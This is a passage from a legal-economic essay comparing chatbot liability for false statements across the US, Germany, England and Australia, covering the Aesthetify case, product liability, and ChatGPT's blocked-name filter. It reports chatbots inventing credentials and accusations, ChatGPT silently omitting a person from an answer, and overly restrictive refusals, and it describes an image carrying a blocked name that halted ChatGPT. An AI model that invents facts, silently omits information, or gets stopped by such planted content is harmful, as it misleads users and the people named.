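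Narayan also said that the Online Safety Act regulates chatbots that let users share content with one another or that search the live internet in response to a prompt. Their providers have duties to deal with illegal content and protect children. A chatbot with neither feature, such as the version of ChatGPT that Riehl used, falls outside this description.

Even for regulated chatbots, the Act does little about defamation. Its duties on illegal content concern criminal offenses, and defamation is only a civil wrong in England. The Act created an offense of sending a false message, but the sender must know that the message is false and intend it to cause harm. Nobody has that knowledge or intention when a model hallucinates. The largest services for sharing content must enforce their own terms, including any ban on deceptive AI-generated content, so Ofcom could act against a social network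 that ignored its own ban. The person the false post was about would still have to sue separately for damages.

### What English law rewards

Audience size matters a great deal under the serious harm test, so Google faces a greater risk of liability for a mistake in an AI Overview that thousands of people see than OpenAI does for the same mistake in one conversation. This gives Google a good reason to check overviews about crime and dishonesty against their sources, or to show an extract from a webpage instead, since *Metropolitan* may still protect snippets. A developer of a private chatbot has less reason to take these precautions, even though a false answer could lead to someone losing their job.

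Developers also benefit under English law from responding quickly to complaints. After *Tamiz*, a developer that promptly removes a false statement may avoid becoming a publisher, or may leave too little harm for a claim. A developer that is already liable can offer a correction, an apology and compensation under the 1996 Act, and judges often reduce damages substantially when the offer comes early. Tweed told Legal IT Insider that getting an AI platform to respond to anything took three weeks. A delay that long is risky if the false statement is still reaching new readers.

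The Taskforce's emphasis on manual review has a mixed effect. A news website is already a publisher, so it benefits from having an editor read AI-written articles, which can prevent mistakes and may make the public interest defense available. But if a company's status is uncertain, reviewing the output could make it a publisher. Prodigy had the same problem in New York when it moderated its message boards. An automated check of an answer against its sources is not manual review, so a developer can use one without this risk.

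The test of practical ability could also discourage developers from keeping control of their models. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can act on a complaint, and may become a publisher if it refuses. A developer that lets customers download the model usually cannot act, so it is less likely to be liable for what the model writes. The victim would then have to complain to each business that uses the model, and nobody would have a legal duty to correct the model itself.

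## False statements to customers and dangerous advice

A false answer can also harm the person who asked for it. A patient might choose a clinic because its chatbot invented a qualification for the doctor, or might be injured by following a chatbot's medical advice. Defamation law doesn't help in either case, because the answer didn't damage the patient's reputation. The patient has to rely on consumer law, negligence or product liability, and often has to sue a different defendant. If a clinic puts another company's chatbot on its website, the clinic is usually liable for what the chatbot tells patients.

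### The Aesthetify case

Aesthetify is a German beauty treatment company. Its managing directors are two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, whom DLA Piper (2026) describes as social media personalities with their own reality show. Neither is a *Facharzt*, the German title for a doctor who has completed recognized specialist training.

On April 3, 2025, someone asked the chatbot on Aesthetify's website whether Rick and Nick were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said they were and offered to book an appointment. In answer to two more questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments", titles that do not exist.

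A consumer association, the Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen, sent Aesthetify a warning letter a week later. Aesthetify immediately switched off the chatbot and had it reprogrammed. It admitted the mistake but would not sign an undertaking, so the association sued for an injunction. German law lets registered consumer associations seek an injunction without finding a customer who believed the false statement.

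The association relied on the Unfair Competition Act, which prohibits businesses from misleading consumers about their qualifications if this could affect a purchase. Aesthetify replied that the answers were not its own conduct, because the chatbot worked autonomously and no person had decided how it should reply. An outside company had built the chatbot and, according to Aesthetify, given it only text from the clinic, none of which called the directors specialists. Aesthetify also argued that customers know AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctors' accurate profiles on the site.

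On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled for the association on every point. It ordered Aesthetify to stop using the titles, with the same maximum fine as in the Hamburg and Munich orders, and to pay €260 for the warning letter.

Their main reason was that a business acts through the technical tools it uses. In a 2021 case about software that assembled contracts from customers' answers, the Federal Court of Justice had treated the assembly as the provider's own activity, although no employee took part. Aesthetify had likewise chosen to run the chatbot and could influence its answers, as the quick repair showed. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the company would have been responsible even if its contractor had programmed the chatbot with only correct data.

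The judges added that Aesthetify would have lost even if it were liable only for failing to take precautions. They reasoned that people considering cosmetic surgery obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, that health care businesses have to be especially careful, and that the false answer had been easy to fix. The last reason relies on hindsight, since blocking a false answer after a complaint is much easier than predicting it. It is persuasive here only because the question was so predictable, and would be weaker if the chatbot had invented a hospital where Dr. Nick once worked.

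The Hamm judges gave permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the case raised new questions about responsibility for a chatbot's false information, and CMS listed the ruling as not final in June 2026. If the higher court adopts their main reason, a business will be responsible for any misleading answer that could affect a purchase, however unexpected. If it adopts only their alternative reason, a business could protect itself by testing the questions customers are likely to ask. The Hamm judges did not decide what happens when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question.

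The judges gave little weight to customers' general knowledge that AI makes mistakes. They reasoned that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that a clinic would be unlikely to install a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it. The law firm DLA Piper sees the ruling as a sign that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a website.

### Who pays in Australia and England

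Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law prohibits misleading or deceptive conduct in trade or commerce. As in Hamm, the claimant does not have to prove fault. In Australia, this also applies to customers who claim money they lost because of the conduct, whereas a German consumer can claim damages only if the business acted intentionally or negligently. If Aesthetify were in Sydney, a patient who paid for treatment because the chatbot had called the doctor a specialist could probably claim the loss. A general warning would help the clinic only if it corrected the false impression.

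The company that supplied the model is harder to hold responsible. In *Google v. ACCC* (2013), Australia's High Court held that Google had not engaged in misleading conduct by displaying misleading advertisements, because ordinary users would have understood that Google was only passing on the advertisers' statements. A model supplier could argue that patients likewise see the clinic as the speaker. Google would have more trouble making this argument about an AI Overview, since no advertiser wrote it.

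But the Australian Consumer Law also exempts many publications by businesses that provide information, an exemption meant mainly for the news media. No court appears to have decided whether chatbot developers qualify. If developers do, consumer law will be much less useful against AI Overviews than Newcomb suggested.

Under English law, a claimant alleging negligent misstatement must prove carelessness. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964), an advertising agency relied on a bank's favorable reference for a client that later failed. The House of Lords held that someone who gives information can owe a duty of care if they take responsibility for it and the recipient reasonably relies on it. The agency still lost, because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility".

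This rule fits a clinic whose chatbot answers questions about its own doctors well, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement supports that view. It fits ChatGPT less well, because English courts normally expect an adviser to know roughly who will rely on the advice and for what purpose, while OpenAI answers strangers on every subject and tells them to check the answers. A user who overpaid tax because of a wrong answer would therefore find it hard to win a claim. OpenAI's warning would not necessarily defeat the claim, because English law limits unfair disclaimers. A business also cannot exclude liability for injuries caused by its negligence.

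A Canadian tribunal applied similar rules in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling, although another page on the website said otherwise. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, and awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages. It saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the website was more reliable than another.

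An English customer may have an easier claim if the false statement led them into a contract with the business that made it. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, the business must pay damages unless it proves it reasonably believed the statement. Nobody at Aesthetify believed that Rick and Nick were specialists, so this defense would fail. The absence of human belief helps the claimant here, but it made actual malice harder for Walters and Starbuck to prove.

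In all these examples, the deployer is an easier target for legal claims than the developer. The deployer can try to recover its losses from the developer, but standard contract terms often prevent this. A developer may therefore pay nothing for an error in its model unless deployers lose enough money to demand a more reliable model or better contract terms.

### The Product Liability Directive

Product liability may apply when false advice injures someone. The EU has had strict liability for defective products since 1985, but lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Member states have until the same date to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

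The Directive covers stand-alone software, including online services and AI systems (Pliauskaite, 2024, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*). The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A business that sells someone else's system under its own name may also count as one, so deployers may face these claims themselves.

The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but need not prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence. They must also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. This could help an injured user who cannot examine the model.

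A developer cannot exclude this liability in its terms of use, although its warnings affect how much safety users can expect. It could argue in its defense that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This defense should rarely work for hallucinations, since developers have been warning users about them for years.

The Directive covers death and injury, including medically recognized harm to mental health. It also covers damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for professional use. Claimants can recover financial losses that follow from such damage, such as wages lost during a hospital stay. The Directive does not cover harm to reputation or pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any of this damage. Wolf River Electric therefore could not use it to claim for its cancelled contracts, nor could the user who overpaid tax.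 Holmen's fear that people would believe he had killed his sons would count only if it caused medically recognized harm to his mental health.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. National law often compensates for more kinds of loss than the Product Liability Directive does, so the proposal might have helped some people who had lost only money. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

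### Krone and the horseradish treatment

Even when someone is injured, a developer can argue that a false answer is mere information. The best precedent for this argument concerns a December 31, 2016 article in the Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung*. It recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain but gave the treatment time in "hours" instead of "minutes", as Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan explain. A reader left the horseradish on her ankle for about three hours, suffered a toxic skin reaction and claimed €4,400 from the publisher.

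The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) held that printing dangerous advice did not make a newspaper a defective product, so the publisher could not be liable without fault under the old directive. The judges treated the advice as a service, unrelated to the printed paper that carried it. 2TG's *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* (2021) describes an earlier case in which a heated mattress burned a boy during surgery. The mattress was a product, but the hospital that used it had only provided a service.

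The new Directive largely keeps this distinction. Its recitals exclude information, such as the content of e-books, from the definition of a product. A developer could argue that software only delivers an answer, as paper delivers an article. On that view, the Directive would cover a chatbot that corrupts a user's files but not one that gives bad medical advice.

That argument overlooks the source of the error. In Krone, a person made the mistake, and nothing was wrong with the paper or ink. If a chatbot reads "minutes" and writes "hours", the error comes from the software itself. A digital thermometer is a closer comparison, because the temperature it displays is information, yet it is plainly defective if it shows a normal temperature during a high fever. A general chatbot doesn't have a single purpose, as a thermometer does, but its developer can still test and improve how it answers medical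 questions.

Whether Krone applies could sensibly depend on where the error originated. If a chatbot accurately quoted the *Kronen-Zeitung* and linked to the article, the false advice would be the newspaper's, and Krone should apply. If the chatbot introduced the error, its developer should not be able to rely on Krone. A paraphrase of several unreliable pages would be harder to classify.

A single mistake might still not prove a defect. Since some false output is unavoidable, courts will have to decide how reliable users can expect a chatbot to be. They will probably set a higher standard for answers about drug doses than for answers about films, and a higher standard for products advertised for medical use.

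The Directive does not apply in England, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the older European model and does not mention software. Australia's consumer law makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from unsafe goods, and it defines goods to include computer software. However, a developer could argue that an online chatbot is a service.

### American claims over chatbots

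A US federal appeals court reached a result like the one in *Krone* in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in the book were not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which pilots use much like a compass, and suggested that software might also be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

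In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app proceed insofar as they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expression within it. Claimants therefore have reason to focus on design. In *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, according to McGuireWoods (2025), the plaintiffs allege that defective design and OpenAI's negligence led ChatGPT to encourage a 23-year-old to isolate himself, and that ChatGPT caused his suicide. That claim does not depend on any false statement. Design and expression are harder to separate when the claim concerns a hallucination, because the alleged defect is closely connected to the false words. For example, a claimant might argue that OpenAI trained the model to guess when it should have admitted uncertainty.

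States have also begun using product liability. Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI includes strict liability claims for defective design and failure to warn, PPC Land reported. On October 14, eight more states sued. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, their suits rely mainly on consumer protection law, though some, such as Arkansas's, add claims of negligence and defective design.

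The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about ChatGPT's safety, but they also object to OpenAI presenting it as "trustworthy and reliable". Their examples of harm include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose civil penalties (Xinhua, 2026, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*). OpenAI has responded that ChatGPT already has protections for children and that the company will keep improving them (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The allegations remain unproven.

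The deception claims concern what OpenAI told the public about its product, so OpenAI could reduce its risk by advertising more modestly without making its answers more accurate. Arizona also alleges that offering "unlicensed, unverified, and often inaccurate" medical, legal and accounting advice is itself unfair. If that claim succeeded, OpenAI would have to improve the advice or stop giving it, not just change its advertising. Section 230 could still be an obstacle, but it is a weaker defense against claims about a company's own promises than against claims about information from other people.

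### Care before the first complaint

These rules give companies a reason to prevent errors that defamation law does not cover. Wrong advice about a drug dose damages nobody's reputation, and the patient may discover the mistake only after taking the drug. Correcting the answer later would not undo the injury or remove the developer's liability for it. A developer that expects claims under the Product Liability Directive therefore has reason to test medical answers before release and keep checking them afterwards. It has much less reason under that law to test answers about tax or history, because errors in those answers rarely injure anyone.

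A deployer can often prevent errors more cheaply by limiting what its chatbot discusses. The Hamm judges expected Aesthetify to anticipate an obvious question about its doctors, which it could have answered from a short list of verified qualifications. Aesthetify instead told its chatbot to reply neutrally to questions containing the word *Facharzt* and added a filter that suppresses the word in its answers. The filter prevents the false claim about Rick and Nick, but it would also stop the chatbot from telling a patient that another doctor at the clinic is a specialist.

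## One false answer under the four regimes

Imagine that an AI summary above ordinary search results says a court convicted a named accountant of fraud. She runs a small private practice and has no criminal record. The summary links to pages about another accountant with the same surname. Forty people, including some of her clients, see the summary and a general warning that AI can make mistakes. She complains through the developer's online form, and two weeks later the accusation appears again in different words.

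The case is invented, though each part resembles a real dispute. The table compares her position in the four regimes. Germany represents the EU because its courts have ruled on AI summaries. "Settled" means legislation or established case law sets the rule, which applies to AI text as it does to any other text. "First-instance only" means only trial courts have applied the rule to AI text. "Untested" means no court appears to have decided the point.

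| Question | United States | Germany | England and Wales | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the developer a publisher? | Probably. *Untested* | Yes, the summary is its own statement. *First-instance only* | Probably, because it uses AI to publish to the public. *Untested* | Probably, because any voluntary part in communicating the words is enough. *Untested* |
| What protection is available? | Section 230 probably does not cover an accusation the system invented. *Untested* | The EU's hosting protection does not apply. *First-instance only* | The defenses for hosts and website operators fit generated text poorly. *Untested* | The search exemption probably covers links and extracts only, and the complaints defense is doubtful. *Untested* |
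| Must she prove fault? | Yes, at least negligence. *Settled* | Not for an injunction, but she must for damages. *Settled* | No. *Settled* | No. *Settled* |
| How much harm is enough? | Some states require proof of injury, while others may presume it. *Settled* | A false claim that damages her reputation is enough. *Settled* | Serious harm, actual or likely. *Settled* | Serious harm in most of the country. *Settled* |
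| What does a general warning change? | It may defeat the claim, depending on what readers knew. *First-instance only* | It is normally no defense. *First-instance only* | It may reduce the harm but will rarely change the meaning. *Untested* | It may reduce the harm but is no defense. *Untested* |
| What does her complaint change? | It helps to prove negligence, or actual malice if she needs it. *First-instance only* | The developer must check the accusation, even if the error is not obvious. *First-instance only* | It makes it harder for the developer to deny being a publisher. *Untested* | A formal notice is normally compulsory before she sues, and gives the developer time to make an offer. *Settled* |
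| What is she likely to get? | Damages for a proven injury. *Untested* | An injunction backed by fines. *First-instance only* | Damages, reduced if the developer makes an early offer. *Untested* | A negotiated correction and payment, or damages. *Untested* |

### How the accountant's claim would go

The rules on fault and harm are settled because they are the ones that apply to newspapers. Most of the uncertainty is about whether the developer is a publisher and whether any protection applies. German courts have answered both questions, but an appeal could change the answers. Google said it would appeal the Munich ruling, according to Security Management. *A German Ruling on AI Overviews* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood in that case as ordinary and the theory of liability as unusual.

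Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, favors the Berlin court's view that an AI summary is still mainly a way to find other people's content. It cites in support an EU code of practice on AI-generated content, which does not treat everything a model writes as authored by its provider. The code is weak support because it is not binding and covers transparency and risk management, not who is liable for a false accusation.

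In Germany the accountant would have a good chance of stopping the accusation within weeks. The developer would have to prove that a court had convicted her, which it could not do. Her own evidence could be simple, since LG München I accepted emailed copies of the overviews and a printout of a results page as proof that Google had displayed them. The court also did not require the publishers to specify the search terms in their request for an injunction.

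The Munich judges left the GDPR aside only because the publishers were companies, and they noted that it generally takes priority over national law. The accountant is an individual, so she might have to rely on the GDPR's right to erasure instead of the German personality right. The developer would probably still lose, since its summary would still contain inaccurate data about her. If she also claimed damages, the unsuccessful complaint would be good evidence of negligence.

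An American court would also ask whether the developer had been careless. Adams quotes Tennessee's version of the test, which covers "negligence in failing to ascertain the truth of the statement". That fits the accountant's case well, because the developer had the linked pages to compare with its summary and, after her complaint, knew which accusation to check. The warning would help the developer less than OpenAI's warnings helped it in Walters, because the forty readers of the answer lack Riehl's inside knowledge.

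She would still have to prove injury in states that do not presume it. Distress can be enough in Tennessee, but the loss of a client who cited the summary as the reason for leaving would be much better evidence, like Wolf River's cancelled contract.

In England and Australia she would not have to prove carelessness, but she would have to show serious harm, which is harder with only forty readers. Their identity matters more than their number, and a judge might infer serious harm if several were clients or likely to become clients, since few accusations could damage an accountant more than fraud. The developer would probably reply that people do not take AI summaries at face value. CMS's *UKJT consultation*, which discusses the Taskforce's January 2026 draft, treats whether people believe AI output as relevant to serious harm.

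Germany is probably the best place for her to get the accusation stopped. England or Australia would be better for claiming money, if she could afford the case and show that a client had left. Her American claim would be reasonable too, mainly because the accusation came back after she complained.

### If the facts were different

If she were a prominent politician instead of an accountant, her American claim would be much harder to win. She would have to prove actual malice, so the claim would depend almost entirely on who at the developer had read her complaint and what they had done about it. Google argued in Starbuck that the plaintiff should have explained how Google could have fixed the problem. Adams knew of no binding authority requiring this at the start of a case, but a jury would probably want that explanation. In the other three regimes, her fame would not require her to prove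 more fault. It might help her in England and Australia, because readers who recognize her name are more likely to think less of her.

If only one person read the answer, the English and Australian claims would usually fail for lack of serious harm, unless that reader acted on the accusation. In the US, telling one other person can count as publication, but she might recover nothing without an injury. The Munich judges did not discuss how many people had read the overviews, so a German injunction might still be available.

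If she had never complained, she would lose her best evidence of negligence in the US and would probably need an expert to show what the developer should have done. If she were a public figure, she would have almost no case there. In Germany, the Munich judges left open whether the duty to check begins before a complaint. An English court might hold the developer liable from the start or, following *Tamiz*, only after a complaint. In most of Australia, a case without a complaint would rarely reach a judge because notice is compulsory.

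Her case would be harder almost everywhere if the accusation appeared in a private chat, because she might never learn of it and the developer could point to warnings earlier in the conversation, as OpenAI did. In Germany, the reasoning that a developer is responsible for text in its own words would also apply to a chat, but the Hamburg and Munich rulings concerned a public post and a search page. The GDPR's accuracy duty applies regardless of audience size, so a data protection complaint might be her most realistic option in the EU.

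### Care and activity

A developer can reduce the number of people it libels by checking its answers more carefully or by giving fewer risky answers. Economists call these choices the level of care and the level of activity. Guerra's *Sharing Residual Liability* traces the distinction to articles Steven Shavell and Polinsky published in 1980, and illustrates it with driving. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year is about ten times as likely to have an accident as someone who drives 1,000. Driving carefully lowers the risk of each mile, and driving less also prevents accidents.

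*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the incentives that the two liability rules create. Under negligence, people who take the required care do not pay for the accidents that still happen, so they have a reason to be careful but no legal reason to do less of the activity. The paper explains that they will carry on until doing a little more brings them no further benefit. Society would be better off if they stopped earlier, when the benefit of doing a little more only just covers the accident losses expected from it. Strict liability makes them pay for every accident they cause, so they have to consider both how carefully they act and how much they do.

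For an AI developer, care includes grounding answers in sources, and activity includes how many questions about named people its system answers. Under the Georgia court's approach in Walters, a developer that takes as much care as its competitors could put a summary above every page of search results without paying for the remaining errors. Where liability is strict, as in England and Australia, each additional summary about someone's criminal record adds a little to the developer's expected cost. The German injunctions fit neither rule because they make the developer pay little for the first mistake.

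Liability matters more here than for many ordinary products because the accountant is not the developer's customer. People who buy a bad toaster can switch brands and tell their friends, but she cannot stop other people from searching for her name. Shavell's textbook, *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2024), treats firms that injure strangers separately from firms that injure their own customers. Users may eventually leave a search company whose summaries are often wrong, but they may never find out that the accusation against the accountant was false.

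### What each response would cost the developer

An example with invented figures shows how liability could change a developer's choice. A system gives a million answers a year in one country, and 10,000 of them contain a defamatory error. Security Management reports that Google told Ars Technica the "overwhelming majority" of its AI Overviews are accurate. This developer could say something similar, since 99 percent of its answers defame nobody.

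Under a lenient regime, these errors cost the developer an expected $20,000 a year in liability, or $2 each. Under a strict regime they cost $100,000, or $10 each. The amounts per error are small because most victims never find out or never sue. The strict figure could represent one successful $100,000 claim every year, and the lenient figure one every five years. "Lenient" and "strict" refer here to the size of the expected bill, and neither figure is an estimate for a real country.

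Printing a warning costs the developer almost nothing, and the liability figures already include any legal benefit from it. Grounding costs $40,000 a year and removes 80 percent of the errors. Refusing all questions of this kind removes every error but costs the developer $70,000 in lost use. Errors cost the same on average, so removing 80 percent of them removes 80 percent of the expected liability.

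| Response (all figures invented) | Cost of the response | Errors left | Total cost, lenient regime | Total cost, strict regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | $0 | 10,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Grounding | $40,000 | 2,000 | $44,000 | $60,000 |
| Refusal | $70,000 | 0 | $70,000 | $70,000 |

Under the lenient regime, the developer's cheapest choice is to print the warning and do nothing else, because grounding would cost $40,000 and save only $16,000 in liability. Under the strict regime, grounding would still cost $40,000 but save $80,000, so it becomes the cheapest choice.

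More generally, if *L* is the expected liability without grounding, the warning costs *L* in total and grounding costs $40,000 + 0.2*L*, so grounding is cheaper once *L* exceeds $50,000. A moderate increase in liability may therefore remove no errors. If the lenient country raised expected liability from $20,000 to $45,000, the developer would pay more and still leave all 10,000 errors in place. At $55,000, it would choose grounding and remove 8,000 of them.

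Under the strict regime, refusal becomes the best choice if lost use falls from $70,000 to $50,000, because grounding still costs $60,000 in total. This could happen if users looking up someone's criminal record were nearly as happy with ordinary links. Under the lenient regime, the developer would still prefer the warning. Grünecker worries that treating every generated answer as the provider's own statement could encourage overly restrictive moderation. In this example, that concern is justified only if the refused answers are worth less than $60,000 to the developer.

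The same figures illustrate Shavell's point about activity. Suppose the strict country switched to a negligence rule and its courts accepted grounding as sufficient care. A developer that grounded its answers would spend $40,000 on grounding and owe nothing for the remaining 2,000 errors. If the answers were worth $50,000 to it, it would keep giving them. Under strict liability it would also pay $20,000 for those errors, bringing its total to $60,000, so it would refuse the questions. Both rules give the developer a reason to ground any answers it gives, but in this example only strict liability gives it a reason to withhold them.

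### One system for several countries

The calculation changes if the developer operates in both countries and can use one grounding system for both. Assume each country accounts for a million answers and 10,000 errors. If the developer chose separately for each country, it would rely on a warning in the lenient one and use grounding in the strict one, at a total cost of $80,000. That would leave 12,000 errors, 10,000 of them in the lenient country.

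If the $40,000 system can serve both countries at no extra cost, the total falls to $64,000: $40,000 for the system, $4,000 in liability in the lenient country and $20,000 in the strict one. Only 4,000 errors remain. People in the lenient country would then get more accurate answers because of the strict country's law, even though their own law gave the developer too little incentive to provide them.

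Sharing can also make grounding cheaper than refusal. If lost use costs $50,000, refusing in the strict country and relying on a warning in the lenient one would cost $70,000, $6,000 more than grounding in both.

These advantages depend on how much of the cost is shared. A developer may need to build a checking system only once, but running it on another million answers takes computing power, and checks in a new language may need separate testing. If lost use stayed at the original $70,000, the developer would extend grounding to the lenient country only if doing so added less than $16,000 in costs. If most of the expense comes from running the checks, the developer might still offer the two countries different levels of accuracy.

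### What the calculation leaves out

Shavell simplified his comparison by assuming that the legal system costs nothing to run, that the parties are indifferent to risk, and that it does not matter who bears the losses. These assumptions also simplify the developer's choice here. In practice, a company that fears one enormous judgment may spend more on accuracy than the average cost of claims would justify, and a small developer that could not pay a judgment may spend less.

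The figure for lost use counts what the developer loses when it refuses, but not what its users lose. An accurate answer about fraud convictions might save someone choosing an accountant a great deal of money. If refusal cost the developer $50,000 and its users another $30,000, the total would be $80,000. Grounding would then be better overall, even if the $100,000 in liability under the strict regime matched the harm done by the errors. The developer would still refuse because it would not bear its users' loss. The calculation also omits the option of refusing only when the system is unsure, which could avoid some of that loss.

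American defamation cases could push the developer toward grounding even when the claimants lose, because it still has to pay its lawyers and experts. If the same 10,000 errors also led to $35,000 a year in defense costs under the lenient regime, their total cost would be $55,000. Grounding would reduce that to $51,000 if defense costs fell in proportion to the errors.

The developer's reputation could have a similar effect. Customers who learn of a serious false accusation may stop trusting the system's other answers, so the developer may have reason to invest in accuracy even without lawsuits. But reputation gives the developer less reason to prevent errors that users cannot recognize. It could also discourage refusals if users regarded a system that often declined to answer as useless.

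The most serious omission for someone like the accountant is the cost of suing. If the 10,000 errors cause $100,000 in harm but the developer pays compensation for only a fifth of it, its expected liability is $20,000, the same as under the lenient regime. It would then choose the warning, even in a country where the accountant did not have to prove fault. England and Australia may therefore be much less strict in practice than their rules suggest. Hood, for example, decided that he could not justify the expense of a trial.

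## Blocked names, regional limits and the choice of forum

A developer that compared its expected liability in each country could refuse risky questions only in the strict ones, or it could turn to regulatory arbitrage. Developers have done things that somewhat resemble both. But the best-known refusals applied across national borders, and companies that treated European users differently have mostly cited privacy or competition law.

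### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer. It showed an error message and ended the session, according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024). Users soon found five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, the Australian mayor; Jonathan Turley, whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment; Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor; David Faber, an anchor on the American channel CNBC; and Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection regulator.

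A filter on the finished text, not the model itself, caused the refusals. In an article reprinted in the Berkman Klein Center's *2024-2025 Update* (2025), Zittrain explains that ChatGPT worked normally if it included his middle initial or used the word "banana" instead of his name. When he asked who had founded the center, which he co-founded, it named two colleagues and left him out. It stopped responding only when he pressed it. A user who had not pressed would have received an incomplete list with no sign that anything was missing.

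OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later added that a tool had "mistakenly flagged" Mayer's name, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). The company told Zittrain that it blocked a tiny number of names, either because of privacy requests or to avoid persistent hallucinations. It said the filter was a patch from early 2023 that it had hardly changed, and that building something more refined was on its to-do list.

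Some of the names fit this explanation. Scorza had written publicly about using the GDPR to have OpenAI delete his data, according to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*. Hood sent his legal threat in March 2023, at about the time of the patch. But Turley wrote in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (2024) that he had never sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Zittrain had not even complained. Apparently, in about 2023, OpenAI checked what ChatGPT wrote about a few professors, found fabrications about him and added him to the list. Nobody has explained Faber's inclusion. Mark Walters was suing OpenAI for defamation at the time, yet Ars Technica found that ChatGPT still wrote his name.

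Zittrain's case shows that OpenAI sometimes looked for errors before anyone objected, although Ars Technica inferred that the blocks probably resulted from complaints. A negligence rule is supposed to encourage this kind of care, but here that care led OpenAI to block Zittrain's name instead of correcting what ChatGPT wrote about him.

### Blocks that crossed borders

Techdirt's American writer got an error when trying to generate text about Hood, whose name should have caused trouble only in Australia if strict liability law had determined where ChatGPT refused. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) also reported that Hood's name still stopped the chatbot after OpenAI had unblocked Mayer's. Turley, Zittrain and Faber are Americans, and American law is the most favorable to developers.

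OpenAI could have limited Hood's block to Australia, since it shut out users in Italy by their IP addresses that same spring. A single worldwide list was probably cheaper to run, and blocking one name barely reduces use of a developer's system. Techdirt suggests that such blocks may be the least costly way to avoid legal threats.

The blocks applied in ChatGPT but not in OpenAI's API, which other businesses use to build on its models, or in its testing site for developers. A clinic's or newspaper's chatbot built on the API could therefore have repeated an accusation that was blocked in ChatGPT.

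Much of the harm falls on people who share a blocked name. Ars Technica suggests that there may be hundreds or even thousands of David Mayers, and that a teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. The filter also let strangers interfere with other people's use of ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in barely legible type on an image of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image. A website owner could similarly have put a blocked name on a page to keep ChatGPT from reading it.

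One possible source of the Mayer block was a theater professor in Manchester who died in 2023. A Chechen rebel had used his name as an alias, which disrupted the professor's travel and banking for years. OpenAI would not say whether this was related to the filter. A filter that matches only letters cannot tell apart people who share a name, and Binns told The Wall Street Journal that developers need a way to do so.

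Turley asks whether there should be a "positive right to be known" and notes that American law has no established precedent for one. He also doubts that companies have much reason to fix such omissions when they face no liability for them. He is probably right about the incentive, because leaving him out is unlikely to cost OpenAI money, whereas saying something false about him could.

### What replaced the filter

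OpenAI unblocked Mayer's name in early December 2024. It is unclear whether the other blocks are still in place.

OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes the company's current, more selective procedure. People can ask OpenAI to keep inaccurate, excessive or irrelevant information about them out of ChatGPT's answers, even if they have no account. They must prove their identity, give reasons and provide links to the relevant chats. OpenAI then weighs the accuracy and sensitivity of the information against the person's public role, the public interest and other factors.

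This could remove one false accusation and leave everything else about the person available. But OpenAI says it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts" and asks for reliable evidence of an error. Someone like Holmen would have to show that he had never been convicted of murder, whereas the Munich court expected Google to prove its accusations.

OpenAI describes the procedure as a right under "some privacy laws, including the GDPR", but it states no geographic limit on who can ask or where a removal takes effect, so it is unclear whether it treats requests from Americans and Germans alike. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* says that the company trains its models to decline some requests for private or sensitive information about individuals, even when the information is public. A trained refusal applies wherever the company offers that model, unless the company adds country-specific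 rules.

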